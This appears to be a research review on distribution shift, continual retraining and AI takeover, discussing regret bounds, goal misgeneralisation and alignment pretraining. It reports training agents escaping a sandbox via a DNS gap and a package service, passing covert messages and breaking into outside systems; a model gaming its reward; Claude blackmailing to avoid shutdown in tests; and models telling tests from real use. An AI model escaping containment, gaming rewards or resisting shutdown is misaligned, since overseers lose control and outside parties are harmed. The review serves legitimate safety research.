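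Testing also takes time. If outside experts spent two weeks examining a model that changed every five hours, it could go through 67 updates before they finished. Any of these updates might weaken its safety training as well as its skills. Even ordinary releases can change behaviour that passed an earlier test, and Abbas and colleagues recommend repeating behavioural tests after every update. Automatic tests can keep up with a five-hour cycle, but they find only the problems they were designed to find.

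### When training reaches the outside world

OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026 involved models it had not released. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), recounts two of them.

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents passed messages to other agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, by leaving files on an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used the service to reach the internet, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible for these actions. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training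 run on hold.

On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training was working on a search-based research question. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names with addresses, and used it to send a question to a chatbot outside the company. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and the agent ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

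OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned to start a new run with better alignment training. It also blocked the DNS route in two independent places and made broader changes that it described over the following weeks.

OpenAI's biggest change was to train its frontier models without internet access. The models now use saved copies and simulations of the web, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models on the live internet* (2026). Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI also placed three barriers around each training job: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a block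 on internet traffic for the whole computing cluster. It then had teams of its strongest models attack these barriers. Their findings included escapes from virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

To deal with failed shutdowns, OpenAI built a central system that can stop any model running on its research computers. According to the company's *Control Room*, output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, a large improvement on two and a half hours. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down. But the 35 seconds don't include the time before that decision, and in September the first alert took up to 15 minutes to appear. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet.

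OpenAI also wants written arguments that a training run is safe, whereas such documents used to be mainly about the finished model. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a goal that AI developers cannot yet meet.

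Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that keeping AI data centres off the internet could force research teams to work inside the data centres, wherever those were located. He was not sure that the safety benefit justified that burden for a company acting alone.

Cursor uses live data to make training more like real use, while OpenAI has made the two less alike for safety. A model trained offline, only on saved and simulated web pages, first encounters live ones after it leaves the sandbox, so better containment during training could mean a larger distribution shift later.

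### The four properties in a 2026 model

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company reviews the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. Jenner's four properties change at different points in this sequence. The table compares the three stages with Composer, which keeps learning after release.

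| Property | OpenAI model in research | Used by OpenAI's staff | Released to the public | Composer with live updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the weights change? | Yes, during training runs | Probably only between versions | Only between versions | Yes, as often as every five hours |
| Are mistakes cheap? | Usually, but not if the model escapes | No | No | No |
| Is the system sandboxed? | Yes, more strictly since the September incident | No | No | No |
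| Are the inputs fixed? | Partly, because the web pages are copies but agents can still create new situations | No, they come from real work | No, and they become much more varied | No, they come from users' projects |

The largest change for an OpenAI model comes before public release, when the company's staff start using it for ordinary work. It can then reach the internet, their Slack messages, OpenAI's source code and its internal computer systems, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Before allowing this, the company tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of past work by Codex, its coding agent, to see how the new model would behave. Once staff are using the model, OpenAI monitors everything it does for them.

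AI companies can also run more powerful systems in research than they offer to customers. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics about fluid flow. This system was larger than the ones customers could use, whereas takeover stories often assume that an AI is weak in training and powerful in deployment.

Composer matches the usual picture of training only in that its weights change. It works on real projects, its mistakes can waste users' time and money, and its inputs vary with what users ask. Jenner's example of a released coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions now describes a commercial product.

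## Does pretraining on much of the internet leave anything new to meet?

Updating a model on recent work, as Cursor does, makes new situations familiar after they have occurred, whereas broad pretraining might make them familiar in advance. The pretraining data cover much of what people have written, including accounts of coups, frauds and computer break-ins, and many stories in which an AI takes over the world. If a takeover depends on an AI facing choices that its training never covered, broad pretraining may leave few such choices.

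### Three kinds of coverage

Suppose a company gives an AI control of its servers. The AI can start and stop programs, read the activity logs and change who has access. During pretraining it read thousands of takeover stories, many with a scene like this one. Its training could have covered the situation in three ways:

1. **Reading.** The AI has read about such situations. It knows what an AI in control of servers could do, what fictional AIs usually do, and what people think of them for doing it.
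2. **Practice.** Developers have put the AI in charge of simulated servers, given it chances to copy itself or switch off the logs, and rewarded it for leaving them alone.
3. **Real opportunity.** Developers have trained the AI when it could actually have seized power, and rewarded it for not doing so.

During pretraining, a model reads about situations it might face, and developers can then let it practice in any situation they think to simulate. But nobody can safely give an AI a real opportunity to take over if it might succeed.

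If an AI could not tell simulated servers from real ones, and it behaved well on the simulated ones, it would behave well on the real ones too. But GPT-5.2 could usually distinguish conventional tests from real use, so developers cannot assume that an AI that behaves well in simulations will also behave well when it has a real opportunity to misbehave.

### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

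Soares predicted that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations better than its alignment. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argued the reverse. It is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, so he expects an AI's sense of what people want to reach further than its abilities. He gives five reasons:

- Developers who train a model on human ratings often build a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. It is usually a small addition to a much larger language model, and it works well without much effort.
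- An AI that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it is bad and leave it alone. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to deal with.
- Checking is often easier than creating. Verifying a proof, for example, generally takes less work than finding one.
- Most human problems come from not knowing what we want or being unable to get it. Few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.
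- Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are any good at getting it.

People also write about their values constantly, so a model learns them while it is learning to predict text.

Quintin Pope made a related case in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes illustrates what the two have in common by saying that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against anyone making one. Human writing is full of such preferences about things that nobody can do yet. Few people could explain how to use a company's servers to take control of a country, but the AI has read plenty of objections to the idea. If it encounters a case that nobody has discussed, it can ask someone or do nothing.

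One reader of Byrnes's review added that the guidance is extremely detailed. It includes court rulings, philosophy books and millions of anecdotes in which people describe what happened, how they felt and what others thought.

This is a good argument against stories in which an AI causes a disaster because it misunderstood what people wanted. It is weaker against the stories in the previous sections, where the AI usually understands what people want. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the same point. It argues that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, which helps a model that acts intelligently in training to keep doing so elsewhere but helps less in keeping it aligned, and that the main obstacle to alignment is not confusion about what its supervisors want. Byrnes likewise asks whether the AI's motivation to be helpful or obedient would survive large changes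 in its ideas and options.

Two AIs could read the same books, give the same answers in an ethics exam, and both leave the server logs switched on, but for different reasons. One might do so because the company wants a record of its work, and the other because it expects someone to notice if the logs stop. Only the first would leave the logs on if it were sure that nobody would notice.

Millidge accepts part of this. He says he does not fully understand how developers could instil values in an AI that acts partly from habit and partly from planning. He also warns that a reward model can have weaknesses that a more powerful model may find if developers train it hard to score well. Four of his five reasons concern how easily an AI can recognise a good outcome, and they would hold even if the AI did not care about good outcomes.

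### Would a good imitator take over?

Another optimistic argument doesn't require the AI to care about anything. An imitation learner is a program that learns to predict what a person would do and then does it. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue as follows:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
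2. An imitator that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human.
3. An advanced imitator imitates well, so it very probably would not do this.

They answer six objections. Three of these suppose that a planner with its own aims could form inside the imitator:

- **Directing attention.** Yudkowsky suggested that accurate prediction requires some part of the program to decide what to think about, and that this part might seize the world's resources in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that its decisions have only ever affected the computation around it. The simplest view that fits its experience is that they affect nothing else, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.
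- **Planning.** Yudkowsky also argued that a program that can simulate human planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree that it could produce a plan of human quality, but point out that nothing inside the program would carry the plan out.
- **Deception.** Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a planner that behaves well during training so that training will not change it, and pursues its own aims after release. Cohen and Hutter reply that in an imitator, this planner would spend all of training approving the work of the part that does the imitating. A fixed "yes" would do the job equally well, so training should gradually wear the planner away. They admit that this reply depends on how the network is built and is not conclusive.

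Two more objections concern which explanation of human behaviour is simplest. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this as well as possible" may be a simpler rule than "achieve this as a human would", and that an imitator might learn it instead. But the imitator has to fit all its data, and even the most painstaking human work doesn't involve conquering the world to be sure of success. Paul Christiano suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that distant intelligent beings are producing its data and could slip in harmful actions at crucial moments. Cohen and Hutter answer that the same explanation without the beings is simpler, so a good predictor would give it more weight.

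The writer Gwern Branwen raises the remaining objection, that the AI with the servers might conclude it is the AI in a takeover story and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone deliberately starts such a story. Even then, the AI would write what a human author would write, and no human author can write a takeover plan that would work.

These replies are convincing about total takeover by a program that only imitates. They are less convincing about smaller disasters, because any novelist could think of deleting a company's backups, and an AI in control of the servers could do it. Human history is also a limited guide, because no person has ever had thousands of copies of themselves working at high speed.

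Cohen and Hutter state the larger limitation themselves. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan far ahead much more dangerous than imitators, because developers train these agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. Today's models are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning. K2-Horizon, for example, learned to predict text and then practised tasks for a score. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose because this protected its reward, not because it was imitating programmers. The imitation argument therefore applies best to a model that has just finished pretraining, and becomes weaker as reinforcement learning continues.

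### What the coin experiments say about variety

CoinRun shows that a large amount of varied training can still leave a model's goal undecided. In a later repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels. When the researchers moved the coin from the right-hand end, the agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent that picked up coins only in passing collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

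Langosco and colleagues also examined how their original agent made decisions. One part chose the moves, and another estimated how much reward was coming. The estimate was highest beside the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin did not change it significantly. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, moving away from the spot with the highest estimate. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, while the agent's skill at the game was intact.

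Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels helped, and so did another kind of variety. Shah and colleagues found that when the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost fifth of a level during training, the agent learned to go for coins anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied how much of this variety is enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can do badly there by pursuing the proxy goal. Let α be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and let the most an agent can earn in any level be 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is no more than α. Suppose that training ends once the agent is within ε of the best possible average. It can then end with an agent that pursues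 the proxy whenever

α ≤ ε

This condition does not include the total number of levels, so adding a billion levels would not rule out the proxy if the same tiny share were distinguishing, unless the extra training also made ε smaller. The result shows only that the wrong goal is possible, so the researchers tested how often it appears in three maze games. In two, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent it. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore does not hold for every game.

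They also tested a method that searches for revealing levels. An agent's regret in a level is the gap between the best possible score and the score it gets:

regret = best possible score − agent's score

A second program keeps selecting levels with high regret. If the agent runs to the corner of a maze instead of the cheese it is supposed to find, the program gives it more mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. In this game, every version of the method worked when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing. The best version worked in all three games even when the share was 1 in 100,000, but it needed to know the best possible score in each level. In the most complicated game, one version that had to estimate this score did worse than ordinary training.

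These experiments are about goals, since the agents could already find their way through the mazes. They suggest that developers should look for situations where a good goal and a bad one lead to different actions, and not just add more text. But the method requires training the agent in those situations and scoring it correctly there, which developers can do with cheese in a maze but not with a real opportunity to seize power.

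### The same test in a language model

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) built a version of this test for language models with up to 110 billion weights. Midtraining is extra training on documents between pretraining and post-training. Some developers use it to teach a model values that they hope will carry over to situations they cannot demonstrate.

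In the experiment, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, a set of fairness rules that never mention price. The researchers first trained the model on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers that follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter's choice was always the cheapest. Like the coin at the end of the level, these examples did not show which goal was right.

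When the two goals later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Another model, trained first on text about profit-seeking dispatchers and then on the same examples, chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The examples fit both goals, and the earlier text determined which one each model followed, as the optimists would hope.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the model should pick the cheapest crew even though this violated the charter. The share of choices that followed the charter fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, though, the model still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In CoinRun, a 2% change had the opposite effect and restored the intended goal.

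Reading was also a poor substitute for practice. In another test, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the model had only read about the other two. It followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. In a smaller model, reading raised the figure only from 26% to 37%. The benefit shrank further when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples. The AI with the servers would be in a similar position if it had read a rule against copying itself but never practised following it.

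A second experiment, with an invented programming language, gave a worse result. The models read descriptions of eight unusual rules and then practised four of them. Practice improved their use of those four but made the models less likely to follow the other four.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of reading the charter documents. In one model, reading them raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the next training stage used worked examples, but by only 8 when it used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Models that did write out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether the models had forgotten some of the rules or were ignoring them.

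The task is simple, and the researchers ran most versions only once. AI companies may also have better methods. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can know a set of values, express support for them and still act against them, with no loss of skill.

### Do stories about bad AIs produce bad AIs?

Takeover stories might do harm by teaching a model that AIs are expected to behave badly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four language models that differed only in their pretraining text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations made up about 1% of the text.

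The researchers then asked the models thousands of questions, each with one acceptable action and one harmful action. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor, which it can make loyal to its developers or to itself. The table gives the share of harmful choices before post-training.

| What the model read about AI | Questions that the invented documents covered | Other questions |
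|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Very little, because the researchers filtered it out | 31% | 22% |
| The usual amount, plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| The usual amount, plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The researchers suggest this is because many of the good documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, whereas the filtered model's training data barely covered such decisions.

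Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, on example conversations and preferred answers. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the usual pretraining data still made the harmful choice 34% of the time on the questions that the documents covered, compared with 9% for the model trained on extra examples of good AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AIs now did better than the one trained on the usual data, so takeover stories evidently do not have to cause lasting damage.

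Training on the added documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by only two to four percentage points. But the main results measure which of two written options a small model expects an AI assistant to choose. The models were too weak to carry out long tasks, and the researchers did not use reinforcement learning. The added documents also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more generally.

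Anthropic has studied the same question in much more capable models. In tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations and included no cases in which it used software tools to act by itself. They think Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from pretraining about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the researchers gave the AI in the scenario a different name.

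This resembles Branwen's idea of an AI that continues a takeover story, but on a far smaller scale. The researchers had written a dramatic scenario but had not asked Claude for fiction. And a human author can plan blackmail in detail, but not the conquest of the world.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model further on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

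How much training helped depended on what the examples taught. Training Claude on about 10,000 examples in which it resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced its overall rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. In the most efficient training, which was quite unlike the tests, Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests, and produced better behaviour in a broader assessment.

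This is the best evidence here that training does not have to include every situation in advance. But it comes from staged tests, and models with different goals could behave well in them. Kutasov and colleagues do not think their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also say that Anthropic's tests cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

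Researchers disagree about how long the benefits last. In Anthropic's experiments, they survived reinforcement learning. But according to Baines and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2026 that the effects of midtraining tended to disappear when models later learned to reason. The aim of the later training may explain the difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. In the charter experiment, a few examples that worked against the documents undid most of their effect. What a model has read may therefore give it a good starting point that later training can strengthen or erase.

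### What the servers would still add

By the time the company hands over its servers, the AI could have read about every part of the situation and practised most of it, but it would not have had a real chance to take control. It might also discover options that none of the stories include.

For situations that training cannot include, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to earlier work on agents that detect when a situation is unfamiliar and ask an expert what to do. Broad pretraining could make that detection harder. An AI trained on thousands of takeover stories may not classify being put in charge of a company's servers as unfamiliar, even though it has never faced a real choice about whether to take over.

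## Does constant retraining remove a shift or spread it over time?

If developers can't train an AI for a situation in advance, they can still train it on that situation afterwards. In 2021, Paul Christiano argued that this can be enough in what he calls low-stakes settings, where no small group of decisions matters much and people care only about the AI's average behaviour over a long period.

Imagine an AI that answers a shop's customer emails. The shop starts selling abroad, and customers begin to ask about customs duties, which the AI's training never covered. The argument goes like this:

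1. The AI gives some bad answers to the new questions.
2. Staff score those answers, and the developers retrain the AI on them.
3. The AI improves. In the meantime, each bad answer has cost the shop no more than an apology or a refund.
4. The total cost of adapting is therefore small, and the developers didn't have to predict the shift.

A setting is low-stakes only if the AI cannot seize resources or corrupt its own training before the next update. Christiano doesn't claim that every setting is low-stakes, and he treats mistakes that retraining cannot undo as a separate problem. He studies the easier, low-stakes case because it removes the problem of distribution shift and leaves one main difficulty, finding a training signal that rewards the right behaviour.

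### How much the shift can cost

Christiano measures the cost as regret, which here means the AI's total loss compared with an aligned model over the same decisions. It depends on three quantities:

- **ρ** (the Greek letter rho) is the largest loss that any one decision can cause, assuming that the AI makes aligned decisions from then on.
- **k** is the retraining delay, counted in decisions.
- **T** is the total number of decisions.

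The goal is to keep regret to the order of

ρk√T

"Of the order of" means that the true limit may be this amount multiplied by a constant, which the examples below take to be 1. If every decision went as badly as possible, the total loss would be ρT, so the limit is a fraction k/√T of that. The table uses ρ = 1 and T = 1,000,000, so √T = 1,000.

| Retraining delay *k* | Limit on regret | Share of the worst possible loss |
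|---|---|---|
| 1 decision | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 decisions | 10,000 | 1% |
| 100 decisions | 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 decisions | 1,000,000 | 100% |

With a delay of 1,000 decisions, the formula guarantees nothing, because regret could never exceed 1,000,000 anyway. The formula's limit shrinks as a share of the maximum possible regret as the AI makes more decisions, but with this delay it would take 10 billion decisions to reach 1%.

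### Where the square root comes from

The proof begins with some bookkeeping. Let U_t(y) be the value that people can expect if the AI gives the output y at decision t and behaves like an aligned model from then on. Let y_t be the output that the AI actually gives, and y*_t the output of an aligned model. Then

regret = Σ [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)]

where Σ means adding up over all the decisions. Suppose three emails are worth 100 to the shop if the AI answers all of them well. After a poor first answer, the most the shop can still get is 98. After a poor second answer it is 97, and the third answer is good. The separate losses of 2, 1 and 0 add up to 3, which is exactly the difference between 100 and 97. A long history of decisions therefore becomes a list of separate losses, none larger than ρ, and training can try to reduce each of them.

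The next step assumes that the loss is a convex function of the AI's settings, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, repeatedly moves the settings a small step downhill. These steps lead towards the bottom of a bowl from any starting point.

The size of the steps matters. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Online Convex Optimization with Arbitrary Delays*, analysed a learner of this kind that receives its feedback late. If the best settings stay the same, their result simplifies to

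regret ≤ D²/η + ηG²kT

Here η is the step size, D is the width of the range of possible settings, and G is the steepest slope of the loss. Small steps make the first term large, because the learner takes a long time to reach the bottom. Large steps make the second term large, because the learner overreacts to each piece of feedback, and a delay makes this worse. The best compromise is η = D/(G√(kT)), which gives

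regret ≤ 2DG√(kT)

This explains the √T in Christiano's formula, but the delay k is now inside the square root. Christiano worked through only the case of k = 1 and expected longer delays to be much the same. A delay adds less loss than his formula allows. With k = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, the new limit is about 3% of the worst possible loss, while his formula gives 100%.

To see why, suppose that feedback takes ten decisions to arrive. Developers could run ten copies of the learner in turn, so that each copy gets its feedback before its next decision. Over T decisions, each copy makes T/10 and has regret of about √(T/10), so their total regret is about √(10T). Wan and colleagues trace this method to work from 2013. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) also gives √(delay × number of decisions) as the best possible order of regret for a constant delay.

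Even the better limit can take a long time to become reassuring. To bring √(k/T) down to 1%, an AI has to operate for 10,000 times its retraining delay. Cursor has updated its Composer model as often as every five hours, and with a delay that long, reaching 1% would take almost six years. But the limit covers the worst possible sequence of inputs, and an ordinary sequence would usually be easier.

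Feedback also arrives faster for some decisions than for others. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on regret for convex losses of roughly √(T + total delay), where T is the number of decisions and the total delay is summed over all of them. If 1% of a million decisions had a delay of 1,000 and the rest had none, the limit would be about 0.33% of the worst possible loss, compared with 3.2% if every decision had that delay. Long delays on a few decisions therefore do much less damage than long delays on all of them, provided that the feedback eventually arrives.

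### A correct training signal

The proof also assumes that developers can measure the value of each output exactly. Christiano says they cannot, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He settles for an AI that does as well as an aligned model according to the best judgement available at the time.

If the signal is wrong, the guarantee is useless no matter how quickly developers retrain. Composer, for example, did well on Cursor's reward when it deliberately made invalid tool requests.

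One reader of Christiano's argument pointed out that retraining shifts the burden of handling new situations from the model to the training signal. The email AI doesn't have to work out what a good answer about customs duties would be, because it can learn from its scores, but somebody at the shop has to know. If nobody does, staff may reward answers that merely sound confident, and the AI will learn to give them.

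Christiano accepts that things could go very badly in a low-stakes world. Even if every large change had to happen in thousands of small pieces, an AI could do enormous harm as long as people didn't understand the pieces.

### Neural networks and the best learnable model

A neural network's loss has many local minima, so neither this proof nor Lee and Zrnic's applies to it. Christiano expects roughly similar behaviour anyway. He argues that if training fails to find the best weights, this will hold back aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any good alignment method also needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thinks this explanation would supply most of what the bound needs. The experiments he knew of were consistent with this view, and he said he would change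 his mind if new ones were not.

These are reasonable grounds for thinking that an aligned AI could compete with an unaligned one, but they don't show that either would make few mistakes. Another reader suggested comparing the AI with whatever people would use in its place. Knowing that its AI is nearly as good as the best model training can find doesn't help the shop much if its own staff answer emails better than that model.

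A related objection is that regret doesn't measure errors caused by what the learner cannot represent. Suppose customers start sending photographs of damaged goods, but the email AI can read only text. No change to its weights will let it see the photographs, so it could have zero regret compared with the best version of itself and still handle these complaints badly.

Christiano agreed that developers need a separate argument that some learnable model would do the job well. For some tasks, they could test this in advance. For others, he would assume that the AI is capable enough to do something important in the world, and then argue that the task in question is not much harder. This reply is sound, but it limits the guarantee to tasks for which somebody has made such an argument.

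Limited computing power creates a similar problem. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner with limited memory and computing power typically keeps making some avoidable errors, however long it learns. Such a learner may have to keep adapting even in a world that never changes, because it cannot hold everything useful at once.

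The bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes occur. In an earlier exchange with Christiano, a reader pointed out that an AI that had made 1,000 fewer mistakes than its bound allowed could get the next 1,000 decisions wrong without breaking the guarantee. Christiano agreed but said its average over a long enough run would still be good. He also agreed that a shift after release could use up this allowance, and that the AI would then need more human feedback to recover. The shop could tolerate 1,000 bad emails in a row, though they would be embarrassing.

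### Fifty units of shift

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much the timing matters. Let the error be the gap between what the AI has learned and how the world is now, and suppose each update closes 20% of it. The world shifts by 50 units in total, either at once or gradually.

| How the 50 units arrive | Largest error | Summed error |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 50 | 250 |
| Ten at a time, every ten updates | About 11 | 250 |
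| One per update | About 5 | 250 |
| Half a unit per update | About 2.5 | 250 |

The last column adds up the error just before every update until the gap has closed. After a jump, the error is 50, then 40, then 32, and so on. With one unit per update, it climbs towards 5 and stays there, because 20% of 5 is exactly the one unit that arrives each time. The sum is the same in every row because each unit contributes

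1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/0.2 = 5

whenever it arrives.

In this model, retraining does remove a shift in the end, but only after the AI has made mistakes because of it. Spreading the shift over time lowers the largest error and leaves the sum as it was. Which of these matters depends on how errors turn into harm:

| How errors cause harm | All at once | One unit per update |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the error | 250 | 250 |
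| In proportion to the square of the error | About 6,900 | About 1,100 |
| Only while the error is above 20 | 5 updates at risk | None |
| Whenever the error is above 1 | 18 updates at risk | 56 updates at risk |

The shop's bad emails fit the first row. A takeover that requires an AI to be badly wrong at one moment fits the third row, and spreading the shift could prevent it. In the last row, where even a small error gives an AI or an attacker an opening, a gradual shift leaves that opening available for three times as long. A lower peak would also do little to prevent the harm in Christiano's story of failing measurements, because that harm comes from small errors that accumulate for years.

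Developers can only partly control these numbers. If they update twice as often, and each update still closes 20% of the gap, the AI's errors last half as long. Under a steady shift, the typical error also halves. But after a sudden jump, the error still starts at 50, because no update can use data from an event that hasn't happened yet.

A retraining delay increases the total error in every case. If every unit of shift goes uncorrected for ten updates while developers collect and check data, the total rises from 250 to 750. A steady shift then produces an error of 15 instead of 5, and after a jump, the error stays at 50 for ten more updates.

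Frequent retraining cannot turn a sudden shift into a gradual one. Developers would have to slow the shift itself, for example by giving a new model access to a company's systems one at a time and retraining it after each step.

### A target that keeps moving

The shift in the table stops after 50 units. If one unit kept arriving with every update, the error would stay at 5 and the sum would grow forever. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) proved a general result of this kind for convex losses in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*. They add up the largest change in the loss function from each decision to the next and call the limit on this total the variation budget, V. A good learner can bring its average regret towards zero if V grows more slowly than the number of decisions. If V grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so does every learner's regret in the worst case, and the average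 regret never disappears.

When feedback is noisy, the best achievable regret is of the order of

V^(1/3) T^(2/3)

so the average regret per decision is about (V/T)^(1/3). Because of the cube root, the world has to change eight times more slowly to halve the average regret. One large jump and many small steps can use up the same budget, in which case the guarantee is the same for both, much as the summed error was in the worked model.

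Besbes and colleagues show that a learner can reach this order by repeatedly restarting from scratch. If it restarts too often, it never learns much, and if it restarts too rarely, it relies on outdated experience. Over a million decisions, it should restart roughly every 10,000 decisions if the budget is 1, and about every 100 if the budget is 1,000.

They also show why the benchmark for a learner's regret matters. Suppose that for the first half of a long period, choosing a number x incurs a loss of x², so the best choice is 0. For the second half the loss is x² − 2x, and the best choice is 1. The best single number for the whole period is 0.5, which incurs 0.25 more loss than necessary at every decision. A learner could therefore have no regret relative to this fixed choice and still do badly throughout.

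The proof behind Christiano's bound uses a fixed target too. He thought similar methods would work for a changing target, and that comparing the AI with the most competent aligned model at the end of training would also be enough. A fixed target restricts a language model less than it restricts a single number, because the same weights can produce different answers when the input includes a new returns policy, but this doesn't help with changes that the input doesn't reveal.

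Wan and colleagues combine a moving target with delayed feedback. Let P be the total distance that the best settings move, measured in widths of the whole range of settings. The best learner's regret is then of the order of

√(kT(P + 1))

and no learner can do better in the worst case. The table shows this as a share of the worst possible loss for a million decisions, again ignoring constants.

| Distance the target moves (P) | Delay of 10 decisions | Delay of 1,000 decisions |
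|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 9 | 1% | 10% |
| 99 | 3% | 32% |
| 999 | 10% | 100% |

Delay and movement multiply each other, so if developers make the retraining delay ten times shorter, the AI can tolerate about ten times as much movement for the same regret. This makes Jenner's suggestion to compare the speed of a shift with the speed of updates more precise. However, it takes the movement as given, and an AI that changes the world could increase P by its own actions.

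### Can a network keep learning?

In the worked model, every update closes 20% of the gap, no matter how many updates came before it. Real neural networks may close a smaller share of the gap with later updates. The image network that Dohare and colleagues trained on 2,000 tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones.

Sudden changes seem to be part of why neural networks lose their ability to learn new tasks. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a small network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. When the labels changed all at once, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When the researchers blended each set of labels into the next in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Larger steps reduced accuracy more, and a small language model trained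 on a series of ciphers showed the same pattern.

Liu and Mou explain this by the shape of the loss. A small change in the task moves the nearest dip only slightly, so the weights can follow it, but after a large change they may be stuck in a dip that is poor for the new task.

This gives a gradual shift an advantage that the worked model leaves out. If a jump of 50 units also made each update close only 10% of the gap instead of 20%, the summed error would double from 250 to 500. But random labels and ciphers are much harsher than most changes in real work, where a model can reuse much of what it already knows.

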